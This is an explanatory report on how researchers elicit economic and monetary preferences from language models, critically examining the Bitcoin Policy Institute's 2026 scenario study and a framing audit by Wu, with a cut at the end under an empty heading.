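# Eliciting Economic and Monetary Preferences from Language Models

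## What it means to ask a language model for an economic preference

A language model is a program that continues text. Since about 2023, economists and computer scientists have given such programs the kinds of economic choices that laboratory economists give students. They ask a model to split a sum with a stranger, choose between a safe payment and a lottery, or say which form of money it would save in. They then use the pattern of answers to infer what they call the model's preferences, such as how strongly it avoids risk or whether it favours the dollar over Bitcoin. Researchers disagree about how much such answers show.

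In March 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a research organisation concerned with Bitcoin policy, released a study of 36 models. The first scenario listed in the study's technical account, *Methodology*, is roughly this: an autonomous AI agent has earned 100,000 units of value from completed tasks and must preserve their purchasing power for five years. Which single instrument would it hold, and why? An instrument here is anything that can serve as money or savings.

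### From prompt to answer

The model receives the question after a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role and manner. In this study, the system prompt casts the model as an independent agent in a digital economy, with no loyalty to any currency. It lists the properties on which the agent should base its decisions, including speed, cost, censorship resistance (whether a third party can block a payment) and counterparty risk (whether someone who owes the money might fail to pay). It also tells the model to leave out disclaimers about being an AI.

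Software joins these instructions to the question and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score for how well that token would continue the text. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The setting called temperature enters through the formula. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, then

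*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Suppose a model is about to name an instrument, its only possible tokens are "Bitcoin" and "Treasury", and "Bitcoin" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model names Bitcoin in about 73% of runs, at 0.7 in 81%, and at 0.3 in 97%. At zero, which software handles as a special case, it names Bitcoin every time. The underlying scores are the same at every temperature. A hundred identical answers at temperature zero can therefore come from a narrow lead, and they amount to roughly one observation.

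If a model names an instrument before giving its reasons, it writes those reasons with the choice already in the text, so they may have played no part in the choice. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which removes this problem, though a chance word early in the reasoning can still change the conclusion.

The scores come from training, which Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) describe in two phases in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it written by people discussing what to buy, how to bargain and what to do when prices rise. In the second phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those ratings, and developers adjust the language model until its replies earn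 high predicted ratings. This usually produces a default persona, the helpful and rather careful assistant that users meet when no prompt sets another role. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, notes that developers instil some tendencies deliberately, such as caution and politeness, while others arise unintentionally from the training text. A leaning towards Treasury bills or Bitcoin could have either origin, and the model's answer alone does not show which.

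### Preference as a tendency to choose

Most researchers in this area avoid claiming that models have desires. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) defines preference as a model's relative tendency to choose an option "under a given frame and choice set". The frame is the role, purpose and criteria that the prompt sets before the model chooses. The quantity of interest is P(*a* | *F*, *S*), the probability that the model picks option *a* given frame *F* and set of options *S*. By this definition, "the model prefers Bitcoin" is incomplete without *F* and *S*.

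A stable value is a much stronger kind of preference, one that persists when the wording, role, answer format and occasion change, and that predicts how the model behaves. Replies to the five-year question can establish a preference only in the weak sense, and even that requires sampling several replies.

It is also unclear whether the reply shows what the model says it would hold, what it would recommend to a customer, or what it would buy with an account under its control. These can differ without contradiction. A customer has an age, debts and a tax bill, and developers train models to be careful with other people's savings. An agent with an account faces fees, spending limits and whatever payment tools its owner has connected. So a model might name Bitcoin for an imaginary software agent, suggest Treasury bills to a retired teacher, and leave the money in cash when it has the authority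 to trade. Some experiments come closer to the last case than the five-year question does. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes tests in which ChatGPT's reasoning model acted as the cash manager in simulated payment scenarios, where no real money moved. The model kept precautionary buffers and put urgent payments first.

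### Revealed preference without consequences

Economists have long had their own reasons to distrust what people say they prefer. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from what she buys and what she could have bought but did not. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) sets out the modern form. An analyst records the list of prices *p*ᵏ and the basket *x*ᵏ that a consumer buys on each of several occasions. Economists call *x*ᵏ "revealed preferred" to another basket *y* if *p*ᵏ·*y* ≤ *p*ᵏ·*x*ᵏ, meaning that *y* would have cost no more. If *y* would have cost less, the preference is strict. The data satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference when no chain of these comparisons leads from one basket to another that is strictly preferred to the first.

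Here is a small example of a violation. In week one, bread costs 1 per loaf and tea costs 2 per packet, and a shopper buys two loaves and four packets. In week two, the prices are swapped, and she buys four loaves and two packets. She spends 10 each week, but the other week's basket would have cost her only 8. If she would always like a little more of something, her choices imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other, which is inconsistent.

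Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which a journal published in 1967, gave economists the central theorem. Purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when there is some utility function, a numerical scale of value on which more can always be better, that makes every purchase the best the consumer could afford. The check is mechanical. The analyst looks for numbers *V*ᵏ and positive numbers λᵏ, one pair for each purchase, such that

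*V*ᵏ ≤ *V*ʲ + λʲ *p*ʲ·(*x*ᵏ − *x*ʲ) for every pair of purchases *j* and *k*.

If such numbers exist, the choices fit a utility function. They may fit many.

The algebra does not require real purchases, so a researcher can run the same check on a model's answers about imaginary budgets. But the theorem concerns only consistency. Inferring what a shopper values from the fact that her choices fit a utility function has always depended on the kind of data used. *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) describes that data as how much of each good a consumer purchased and at what prices. The shopper paid for one basket and went home without the other, whereas a model that answers the five-year question spends nothing. The 100,000 units do not exist, nobody checks their purchasing power five years later, and the next run ordinarily starts with no record of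 the choice.

Researchers use the terms "stated preference" and "revealed preference" in different ways. Broadly, a stated preference is what a model says it prefers, and a revealed preference is what its choices in a task imply. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) defines stated preferences as the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts, and revealed preferences as its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that a detailed scenario is still hypothetical, and that a model told it is in charge of a runaway trolley has no good reason to infer that it faces an actual choice. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they had picked. They compare this to paying laboratory subjects according to their choices, except that the stake is the task itself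 instead of money.

The objection seems right, and it applies directly to money. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's summary of its results, *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, refers to the models' "revealed preferences", but by the stricter usage the answers are stated preferences. The remedy is harder to apply here, because a researcher can make a model alphabetise the list it chose to alphabetise but cannot easily make it live for five years on the savings it chose. It is also unclear whether a model loses anything by performing a dull task, as a shopper does by making a bad purchase. Still, the design of Wang and colleagues links the choice to the model's next behaviour, which the five-year question does not.

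### Four functions of money and the instruments on offer

Saving for five years is only one use of money. A *store of value* keeps its purchasing power over time. A *medium of exchange* is what people pay with for goods and services, so it must be easy to transfer and divide, and others must readily accept it. A *unit of account* is the measure in which sellers quote prices and parties write contracts. The institute's scenarios add *settlement*, the final discharge of a debt, as when a cross-border payment becomes irreversible. One instrument rarely serves all four functions well, so a model can consistently name different instruments for saving and for spending.

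The most familiar instruments are fiat money, currency that a state issues and does not redeem for any commodity, and the bank money denominated in it. Dollar cash keeps its face value but loses purchasing power to inflation. A bank deposit is a claim on a bank and may pay interest. A US Treasury bill is a loan to the American government for a year or less, so someone saving for five years would have to keep buying new ones. Gold has no issuer that could default, but its price fluctuates. Bitcoin is a digital currency with no issuer, a supply capped by its software, and a price that has swung widely. Ethereum is a rival network that can also run programs, and its currency, ether, is often called Ethereum too. Stablecoins such as USDC and USDT are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed price against a currency, usually the dollar. They can be sent like Bitcoin but lose purchasing power to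 inflation like cash. Wu's list adds an S&P 500 index fund and residential property, which most people would sooner call investments than money. The institute's categories also include tokens that represent physical or financial assets, and units of computing power such as an hour's use of a graphics processor.

### From simulated people to audited models

The practice began as a way to study humans. John Horton's first draft on "*Homo silicus*", written in 2023 using GPT-3 models, proposed that economists treat a language model as they treat *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of their theories, by giving it preferences and information, putting it in a situation, and seeing what it does. In one experiment, the researchers assigned the model political views and asked whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the original human respondents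 had called this "unfair" or "very unfair". "Socialist" agents condemned the rise, while "libertarian" ones tolerated it. In a game of dividing money, a model told to care only about equity chose the equal split, and one told to be selfish took the larger payoff. Others soon tested GPT models as economic subjects in their own right. Cook and colleagues, reviewing that early work, report that models were highly consistent in dividing budgets, sometimes scoring higher than humans, and that they made fair offers and rejected unfair ones in bargaining games.

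Horton and colleagues still describe their models as tools for understanding people. Cook and colleagues, Wu and others use the same methods to study the models themselves, partly because models now give financial advice and act as agents. Researchers simulating people can treat the assigned role as the experimental treatment and use human data to check whether it worked. If they are studying the model's own preferences, they have no human answer to match, and the assigned role becomes a rival explanation for whatever the model chooses. Horton and colleagues also answer the complaint that models learn from what people say rather than what they do. They note that the training text contains records of purchases, ratings and frank accounts of how people bargain. This is a fair defence of using a model as a stand-in for shoppers, but the model still has nothing to lose when it makes a choice.

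### Five tests of a stable value

An audit that claims to have found a stable value should be able to show that the preference survives five kinds of check.

The easiest way to test whether a model's preference is stable is to give it the same prompt many times, at a temperature above zero and on different days, and count the answers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute ran its scenarios at three temperatures and found that Bitcoin's share of all answers stayed between 48.1% and 48.7%. It concluded that the preferences lie in the models' weights, the numbers set during training. The steady share makes sampling noise an unlikely explanation for the total. But it is an average over 36 models and 28 questions, so individual answers could flip in both directions without changing it. The system prompt also stayed the same throughout, so these runs could not measure its influence.

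Researchers therefore need to vary how they frame the question. Wu asked nine models to rank eight instruments and found that Bitcoin's average position rose from about fifth in a prompt about reliable money to nearly first in a prompt written on behalf of an autonomous economic agent. The models could still have an orderly view of which money suits which purpose, just as a human saver chooses differently for a pension than for fleeing across a border. A shift is stronger evidence against a stable preference when the purpose stays fixed and only the wording changes. Horton and colleagues also warn that a researcher can try prompts until one gives the desired result, so they recommend reporting many variations and publishing the code.

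The same question can also be asked in different formats, which may require a choice between two options, ask for a ranking or allow the model to decline. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing pairs of abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness. Between 48% and 100% of each model's replies were neutral. These were moral values, not currencies, but the result gives reason to suspect that models make some of the firm monetary choices in forced-choice studies because they have no other way to answer.

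Internal consistency is the test derived from Afriat's work. A model that ranks gold above cash and cash above Bitcoin should not rank Bitcoin above gold, and the amounts it states should agree with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between two stated prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other, but the study found large and persistent discrepancies. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own. Passing the test would also be weak evidence that a model has preferences, because a program that always picks the alphabetically first instrument is consistent too.

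The hardest test is whether a model's answers predict what it does. For the five-year question, a researcher would give an agent a funded account, let it buy several instruments, leave the earlier question out of the prompt, and compare its holdings with what the same model had said. Results from less demanding comparisons depend heavily on how the researcher asks. For one large Llama model, Mahajan and colleagues found that the rank correlation between stated values and choices in written dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the questions about its values. The Bitcoin Policy Institute does not claim to have shown that answers predict conduct, and it lists among its study's limitations that the preferences of language models "do not predict real-world adoption".

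## A scenario battery that asked 36 models which money they would use

The Bitcoin Policy Institute set out to learn what frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, choose as money and why, when a prompt casts them as autonomous economic agents free to pick any instrument. The question therefore concerns models playing a role, but the institute left that condition out of its headline. Its *Study* (2026), the press release that announced the results on 3 March, opens with the claim that AI models "overwhelmingly prefer" Bitcoin and digital money to traditional fiat.

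The study has four authors. Luke Danielian is a computer science student at the University of Maryland and an intern at the institute. Conner Brown is a lawyer who led Senator Lummis's work on Bitcoin and AI policy. Ken Egan spent two decades at the CIA and the State Department and has headed operations at a blockchain analysis firm. David Zell founded the institute after directing policy at BTC Inc, a Bitcoin media company, where he ran education and advocacy.

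The Bitcoin Policy Institute describes itself as a nonpartisan, nonprofit research organisation, but it also works on persuasion. In August 2026 it published *New National Survey Identifies the Bitcoin Messages That Resonate With Everyday Americans*, based on polling and on focus groups with "Bitcoin-persuadable non-owners". The institute's head of research said the work would show Bitcoiners how to communicate with everyone else. The institute therefore has an obvious interest in the finding that language models choose Bitcoin when they reason about money.

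This interest does not make the counts wrong. The institute published its system prompt and its instructions for sorting the replies, so outsiders can examine both. The interest matters more for decisions that can't be checked by counting replies, such as which situations to ask about and which answers to add together for a headline.

### Twenty-eight scenarios, nine times each

The researchers wrote seven scenarios for each of the four functions of money. The savings scenarios, listed by the Bitcoin Policy Institute in its methodology, include these:

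- An agent is building an emergency reserve of 30,000 units. It may need the money at short notice at any point in the next three years, so the reserve must hold its value and convert quickly.
- An agent manages 500,000 units for a collective of AI agents, which needs cash from day to day and also wants to preserve its wealth. What single asset should form the core of the treasury?
- An agent must store 200,000 units for a successor that will take over in 10 to 20 years. Nobody will manage the savings in the meantime, and they must not depend on any single institution surviving that long.

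Several instruments, including a bank deposit, could suit the emergency reserve scenario, but the third scenario almost rules out a deposit. Most of the savings scenarios also allow only one instrument, so a model inclined to split its money among several had to choose one.

The payment scenarios cover purchases of services and computing power, and transfers between agents. In the unit-of-account scenarios, the model chooses how to price its services, denominate a contract or benchmark value. The settlement scenarios deal with cross-border payments, irreversible transactions and disputes.

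The researchers offered no answer choices because they wanted to avoid anchoring, in which a suggested answer influences the response. A model given a list of Bitcoin, cash and gold might name Bitcoin partly because it is listed, and the list would also indicate which answers the researchers considered reasonable. An open question allows other answers, but the free-text replies must then be classified, which the institute did with another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Omitting the choices also doesn't remove suggestions elsewhere in the prompt, where the institute had named the properties that the agent should care about.

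Each model received every scenario nine times, at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, with three seeds at each. A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws, and where a system supports it, reusing a seed should reproduce the same draws. The total is therefore

28 scenarios × 3 temperatures × 3 seeds × 36 models = 9,072 replies,

or 252 for each model. The models came from six developers, and they were not all at the frontier. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Models*, a page of results for each system, runs from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then one of the most capable models available, down to the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic supplied twelve of the 36, and the other developers four or five each.

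The institute's "9,072 controlled experiments" are more accurately described as 1,008 pairings of a model with a scenario, each repeated nine times. The institute describes temperature zero as fully deterministic, so the three seeds at that setting should return the same reply. The margin of error on a share near one half would be about one percentage point if all 9,072 replies were independent, and about three points if the nine replies in each pairing were always identical. Either margin is small compared with the differences the study found, but neither includes the uncertainty from the choice of these 28 scenarios.

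### Bitcoin for savings, stablecoins for payments

The Bitcoin Policy Institute counted 4,378 replies for Bitcoin, 3,013 for stablecoins and 809 for fiat and bank money in all. Of the 36 models, 22 chose Bitcoin most often, and none chose fiat most often. The table gives the percentage of replies for each function, and each of the first four columns is based on 2,268 replies.

| Instrument | Store of value | Unit of account | Medium of exchange | Settlement | All replies |
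|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 79.1 | 47.0 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 48.3 |
| Stablecoins | 6.7 | 29.5 | 53.2 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| Fiat and bank money | 6.0 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Other cryptocurrencies | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Tokenised assets, including gold | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Energy or computing units | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Unclassified | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

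Bitcoin leads overall because of the savings scenarios. In the other three groups combined, stablecoins come first with 42.0% and Bitcoin second with 38.0%. Each function has the same number of scenarios, so Bitcoin's overall 48.3% is the average of the four columns. A battery of mostly payment questions would have put stablecoins first. The overall figure therefore depends on the institute's mix of questions as much as on the models.

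The differences between columns are more informative. Under the same system prompt, the same models named Bitcoin in 79.1% of replies about savings and 36.0% of replies about payments, so the system prompt alone cannot explain the 43-point gap. The models were responding to the task, and the direction of the difference makes some economic sense, because a volatile price is a bigger problem for someone paying an invoice next week than for someone saving for a decade. The gap does not show how far the models were responding to saving itself and how far to conditions that the savings scenarios add, such as independence from banks and governments.

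By the institute's own figures, the scenario mattered at least as much as the developer, although the institute reports that the gap between developers was wider than any gap produced by "scenario type". Anthropic's models averaged 68.0% for Bitcoin and OpenAI's 25.9%, a difference of about 42 points, while the savings and settlement scenarios differed by 48 points.

Eighty-six replies proposed energy or computing units, such as kilowatt-hours or hours on a graphics processor. The institute presents them under the heading "AI Models Invented Their Own Currency" and calls the behaviour emergent. All 86 came from the unit-of-account scenarios, and no model proposed saving or paying in such units. This makes the replies less exotic than the heading suggests, since a company that sells computing time could sensibly quote its prices in processor-hours and still collect dollars. The system prompt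 had also told each model that it manages its own computational resources, which may have suggested computing units. An advantage of the open format is that it allowed these replies, which a list of ordinary currencies would have excluded.

The institute's other headline figure is that 91% of replies favoured "digitally-native" money over fiat. This figure excludes unclassified replies and counts stablecoins as digital money, although most stablecoins track the dollar. *AI Agents Love to Hold Bitcoin and Spend Stablecoins, Study Finds*, from the technology news site Gizmodo, points out that the data look very different to anyone who regards stablecoins as an extension of the traditional financial system. Together, stablecoins and fiat received 42.1% of all replies and 58.3% of those about payments. At least in this role, the models turned away from bank transfers and cash much more than from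 the dollar as a measure of value.

### What the temperature settings tested

The Bitcoin Policy Institute collected 3,024 replies at each of the three temperatures, and Bitcoin's share varied by only 0.6 percentage points between them. The other categories' shares were similarly stable. If each reply were an independent draw with a 48% chance of naming Bitcoin, chance alone would typically produce a larger gap, about 1.5 points, between the highest and lowest of the three shares. There is therefore no sign that temperature affected Bitcoin's overall share, and anyone who repeated the exercise with the same models and prompts should expect nearly the same 48%.

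Individual answers can be noisy even when the total is steady. Suppose a model choosing between Bitcoin and a Treasury bill scores Bitcoin one point higher in one scenario and one point lower in another. At a temperature of 0.7, it picks Bitcoin in 81% of replies to the first and 19% of replies to the second. At zero, it always picks Bitcoin in the first and never in the second. The average is 50% at both temperatures, but at 0.7 about one in five answers goes against the option the model scores higher. The institute could address this with the data it already has by reporting how often the nine replies in each pairing agree.

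For some models, the temperature never changed. The Bitcoin Policy Institute marks at least five as reasoning models that did not support the temperature and seed settings: o3-mini High and o4-mini High from OpenAI, and M1, M2 and M2.1 from MiniMax. It collected all their replies at the default temperature and describes the temperature labels as "nominal". These five models account for 1,260 replies, about 14% of the total. Any difference between their labeled temperatures is due to chance, so including them helps make the pooled figures look flat across temperatures.

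The small spread also cannot support the institute's conclusion that the preferences lie in the models' weights, because the system prompt never changed. To measure the effect of the prompt's wording, the institute would have had to vary it, for instance by running the same scenarios with no assigned role or with a role such as adviser to a household.

### From answers to a forecast of demand

The Bitcoin Policy Institute concluded from the results that AI agents "will demand Bitcoin infrastructure". By this it means payment systems built for Bitcoin, tools for self-custody (holding the cryptographic keys to one's own coins instead of leaving them with a company) and links to the Lightning Network, which handles fast, small Bitcoin payments. It advises policymakers and financial institutions to prepare for autonomous agents as significant participants in monetary networks. It also argues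 that the models independently converged on a two-tier system, with hard money for saving and a more liquid instrument for spending, and that this may be an "emergent optimal monetary structure" for digital economies.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute is much more cautious in the limitations it lists in its methodology. The study covers only 36 models from six developers. The system prompt's framing "may influence results", and future work will test other framings. The preferences do not predict real-world adoption, and the results "indicate training data patterns, not prescriptive recommendations". The press release repeats both conclusions but omits all of these limitations.

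The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the limitations. If the answers do not predict adoption, they cannot support a forecast of demand without further evidence. An agent would have to act on its stated preference, its owner would have to let it choose the means of payment, and the seller would have to accept that payment. Gizmodo similarly observes that people still control the agents and that Visa and other established firms are adapting their own systems for agents.

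BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was more careful when it cited the study in a paper on AI agents and payments. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why BlackRock Thinks AI Agents Could Run On Stablecoins And Bitcoin* (2026), which calls the institute a Bitcoin advocacy group, BlackRock saw in the findings a "potential AI-native monetary architecture" with stablecoins for transactions and Bitcoin as a store of value. It added that the results reflect simulated responses rather than observed behaviour, and that payments by agents are still at an early stage. BlackRock's own argument for stablecoins is that they give agents a reliable unit of account, but the models in the March study preferred Bitcoin for that function.

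The two-tier pattern has firmer support because it appears directly in the table, but the models may not have reached it "independently". They learned from overlapping collections of text, including years of commentary in which Bitcoin's supporters call it digital gold. Agreement among 36 models could mean that each worked out the same sensible arrangement, or that all of them absorbed the same commentary. The institute's own remark about training data patterns favours the second explanation. The study also did not test whether the arrangement is optimal, which would require measuring how agents fare under different monies, perhaps in a simulated economy with changing prices. Gizmodo noted at the time that Bitcoin had fallen by as much as half from its peak the previous October, a drop that would have mattered to an agent holding a three-year emergency reserve in it.

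Gizmodo also asked several chatbots about the study. xAI's Grok endorsed it and said the results matched how it evaluates money "when reasoning from scratch", though Grok 4 had chosen Bitcoin in only half of its replies in the study. ChatGPT and Claude objected to the idea that agents have financial preferences, and Claude suggested that the study measured the monetary reasoning that emerges when a prompt frames models as economic agents. These opinions are no better as evidence than the replies in the study, but Claude's description is close to the institute's original research question.

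### The second run

Later in 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute asked 13 new models from nine developers the same questions. It kept the system prompt and classification method, but asked each question nine times at each developer's default settings instead of using the three temperatures. This produced 3,276 replies, or 819 for each function.

In the second run, Bitcoin again led for savings, though its share fell from 79.1% to 70.8%. Stablecoins again led for payments, where their share rose from 53.2% to 73.5%, and for settlement, where it rose from 43.4% to 46.9%. For unit of account, Bitcoin led the first run with 47.0% and fiat received 15.7%, but fiat led the second run with 46.9%.

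The institute says the new data confirm its earlier results. That is fair for savings and payments, where the same instruments came first among models that were not in the first run, but not for the unit of account, where a different one came first on identical questions. The March claim that models reject fiat also looks weaker, since the newer models chose fiat most often for setting prices and keeping accounts.

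The reason for the shift is unclear because no model took part in both runs. It could reflect a trend in how developers train their models or a different mix of developers. Anthropic, whose models favoured Bitcoin most strongly, had supplied a third of the first group. Including a few of the original models in the second run would have helped to separate these explanations. The second run also used the same system prompt, so it could not show whether a different framing would change the results, although the institute had named alternative framings as future work. Its write-up added a caveat missing from the March summary of results, that the study "does not observe agents spending or saving actual money".

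As of October 2026, no outside group appears to have rerun the battery, and the institute does not appear to have released the individual replies, which others would need to check its classifications. The closest thing to an independent check is Wu's audit, which started from the institute's claim but had models rank eight named instruments instead. The list contained no stablecoins, so the audit could not test the two-tier pattern directly. Under its prompt about stores of value, which was separate from the one about an autonomous agent, Bitcoin's average position was 5.4 out of eight, and it ranked above the Treasury bill in only 19% of the rankings.

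## How the assigned role and the question change the ranking of monies

Bitcoin dominated the savings replies in the March study but did badly as a store of value in Wu's audit. The two exercises used very different prompts, but both included models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so differences in developers are unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

### The system prompt, clause by clause

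The Bitcoin Policy Institute states that no prompt mentioned Bitcoin and that "No bias toward any currency was introduced". Neither the system prompt nor any of the seven savings scenarios names a currency, which is consistent with the first claim, but the second claim does not follow from the first.

The prompt begins by assigning the model the role of "an autonomous AI agent operating independently in a digital economy". Banks open accounts for people and organisations whose identity they have checked. A program acting alone would struggle to get a deposit account or buy a Treasury bill, but it can hold bitcoin or a stablecoin with only a cryptographic key. A model that takes the role literally may therefore pass over the deposit because the agent could not have one, even if it would otherwise rank deposits higher for saving. A company that runs an agent could open the account itself, but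 the prompt includes no such company.

The agent bases its decisions purely on reliability, speed, cost-efficiency, censorship resistance, programmability, counterparty risk, volatility and long-term value preservation. Censorship resistance and counterparty risk clearly favor Bitcoin over a bank deposit, because a bank can freeze an account or fail. Volatility counts heavily against Bitcoin. Programmability, the ability to attach conditions to a payment in software, suits ether and many stablecoins better than Bitcoin, whose scripting language is limited. The omissions tilt the list more than the included criteria do. It leaves out interest, deposit insurance, tax, legal recourse after a fraud or a mistaken payment, and whether the people the agent must pay will accept the instrument. Most of these would favor a deposit or a Treasury bill.

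The prompt then states that the model need not be neutral and should say so directly if one option is superior. Finally, it bans disclaimers and instructs the model to behave as "a genuine economic actor making real decisions". These instructions do not obviously favour any currency, but they discourage replies such as "a program has no savings" or "my owner should decide". Such replies would have been useful evidence about whether the models have monetary preferences outside the role.

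### How a prompt can favour an instrument without naming it

A simple way to model the effect of such a list is as a weighted score. Let *s*_c(*a*) be how well instrument *a* does on criterion *c*, and let *w*_c(*F*) be the weight that criterion carries under frame *F*. The total score is

*V*(*a* | *F*) = Σ_c *w*_c(*F*) · *s*_c(*a*).

Listing a criterion raises its weight, and an instruction to decide purely on the listed properties pushes every other weight towards zero.

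In his audit, Wu marked each instrument as having or lacking eight properties. The Treasury bill has four of them: government backing, high liquidity, a history of more than fifty years, and interest. Bitcoin has two, a fixed or scarce supply and decentralisation. A prompt that counts all eight properties equally would favour the Treasury bill by four to two, while one that lists only scarcity and decentralisation would favour Bitcoin by two to zero. Neither prompt names an instrument, and the facts about the instruments are the same in both.

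A language model could also choose Bitcoin by association, without comparing the options. Blockworks' *Will AIs choose bitcoin?*, a commentary from a crypto news company, suggests that the researchers "may have led the witness a little" with terms such as censorship resistance, programmability and long-term value preservation. People have spent a decade explaining online how crypto provides these things, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on those explanations would recommend crypto when a prompt uses the same terms.

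This criticism seems largely right, but Blockworks goes too far in treating the results as "definitive evidence" that the crypto community has flooded the training data with its worldview. Such evidence would require a prompt without these terms, and the March study never used one. The cue also did not determine the answer, since the models still preferred stablecoins for payments.

Even a mild cue may have a large effect on a model's answers. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) tested leading models with defaults, suggestions and highlighted information, and found that their behaviour often differed substantially from that of humans. Researchers therefore can't use intuitions about human survey respondents to judge how much a list of eight criteria affects a model's ranking of monies.

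### Savings scenarios that exclude ordinary money

The scenarios add their own conditions. One describes an agent that operates in several countries and wants to store 75,000 units in a way "not tied to any single country's monetary policy or banking system". This requirement excludes dollar cash, a bank deposit and a Treasury bill. Read strictly, it also excludes a dollar stablecoin, whose purchasing power depends on American monetary policy. Gold, Bitcoin and a few other assets remain.

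Two more scenarios have a similar effect. One asks for savings with as little dependence as possible on "any single third party, institution, or platform". The other is the long transfer to a successor agent, with no manager and no reliance on any one institution. A Treasury bill doesn't meet these conditions, because it depends on the US government and somebody has to keep replacing it. Gold also fits poorly, because software cannot guard a bar and storing it in a vault means relying on an institution. Bitcoin is almost the only familiar instrument that meets every condition.

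In a fourth scenario, an agent worries about losing purchasing power over the long term. That counts against cash and stablecoins but leaves shares, gold and inflation-linked government bonds as options. The other three scenarios (the five-year store, the collective treasury and the emergency reserve) do not, as written, exclude conventional money.

These questions are reasonable because some savers do want money that no single government controls, and it is interesting to know what a model would suggest to them. The problem is that the Bitcoin Policy Institute pools the answers and presents 79.1% as the models' choice of long-term savings.

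The exclusions can explain only part of Bitcoin's share of the savings replies. Each scenario supplied a seventh of those replies. If every reply to the three scenarios that exclude state and bank money named Bitcoin, the other four must have averaged 63% to produce the published total. If every reply to the inflation scenario also named Bitcoin, the average was still 51% in the three open scenarios, where a deposit or a Treasury bill was a natural answer. Loaded questions can't explain that 51%, so the cause must lie in the models, in the system prompt that accompanied every scenario, or in both.

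### Eight frames for the same eight instruments

Wu, of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, ran the audit in May and June 2026. He had nine models rank eight instruments: dollar cash, a bank deposit, a Treasury bill, gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, an S&P 500 index fund and residential property. In the basic version, the models ranked them "from most to least reliable as money". The other seven versions changed only the criterion. Each model answered each version ten times at temperature zero, with the instruments in a new random order every time. Of the 720 replies, 709 contained a usable ranking.

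A rank of 1 is best, 8 is worst, and an instrument that the models placed at random would average 4.5.

| Frame | Bitcoin's mean rank | Bitcoin in top three | Bitcoin above Treasury bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.11 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Store of value | 5.38 | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Reliable money | 5.01 | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 | 57.8% | 90.0% |
| Portfolio diversifier | 3.10 | 65.5% | 69.0% |
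| Investment return | 3.02 | 77.3% | 88.6% |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.51 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Autonomous economic agent | 1.20 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The top and bottom rows differ by almost five places out of a possible seven. Bitcoin's mean rank of 1.20 for an autonomous agent implies that it came first in roughly 80% or more of those rankings. Grok 4.3 ranked Bitcoin 4.6 on average as reliable money, but first every time for an agent or in a crisis.

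Most of these changes in ranking make economic sense. Bitcoin ranks above Treasury bills in 90% of rankings for exchange because hardly anyone can pay a supplier with a Treasury bill. An instrument that banks cannot block is clearly useful under capital controls, which are government limits on moving money abroad. An investor looking for returns cares less about price volatility than a central bank choosing reserves does.

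The autonomous-agent frame is harder to explain this way, because it specifies who holds the money, not what the money is for. An agent that wants to keep its purchasing power for five years needs the same thing from an instrument as a person does, but its access to instruments differs, and a model may be considering which ones a program could hold. A researcher could test this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the agent's owner has opened bank and brokerage accounts for it. If Bitcoin then dropped to fifth place, the models had been reasoning about access. If it stayed first, association with the words "autonomous agent" would become the more likely explanation.

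The holding period matters too. In a supplementary test, Wu had eleven models rank a slightly different list under three prompts. When asked which instruments were trustworthy as a store of value, all eleven put Bitcoin in the bottom half, with mean ranks from 5.0 to 7.8. When asked which were best to hold for ten years, every model ranked it higher, and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put it first every time. The phrase "best to hold" invites a model to think about returns, though an economist might regard the two questions as nearly the same. Most of the institute's savings scenarios specify periods of three years or more, so the horizon may have raised Bitcoin's share independently of the agent role.

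### Names against descriptions

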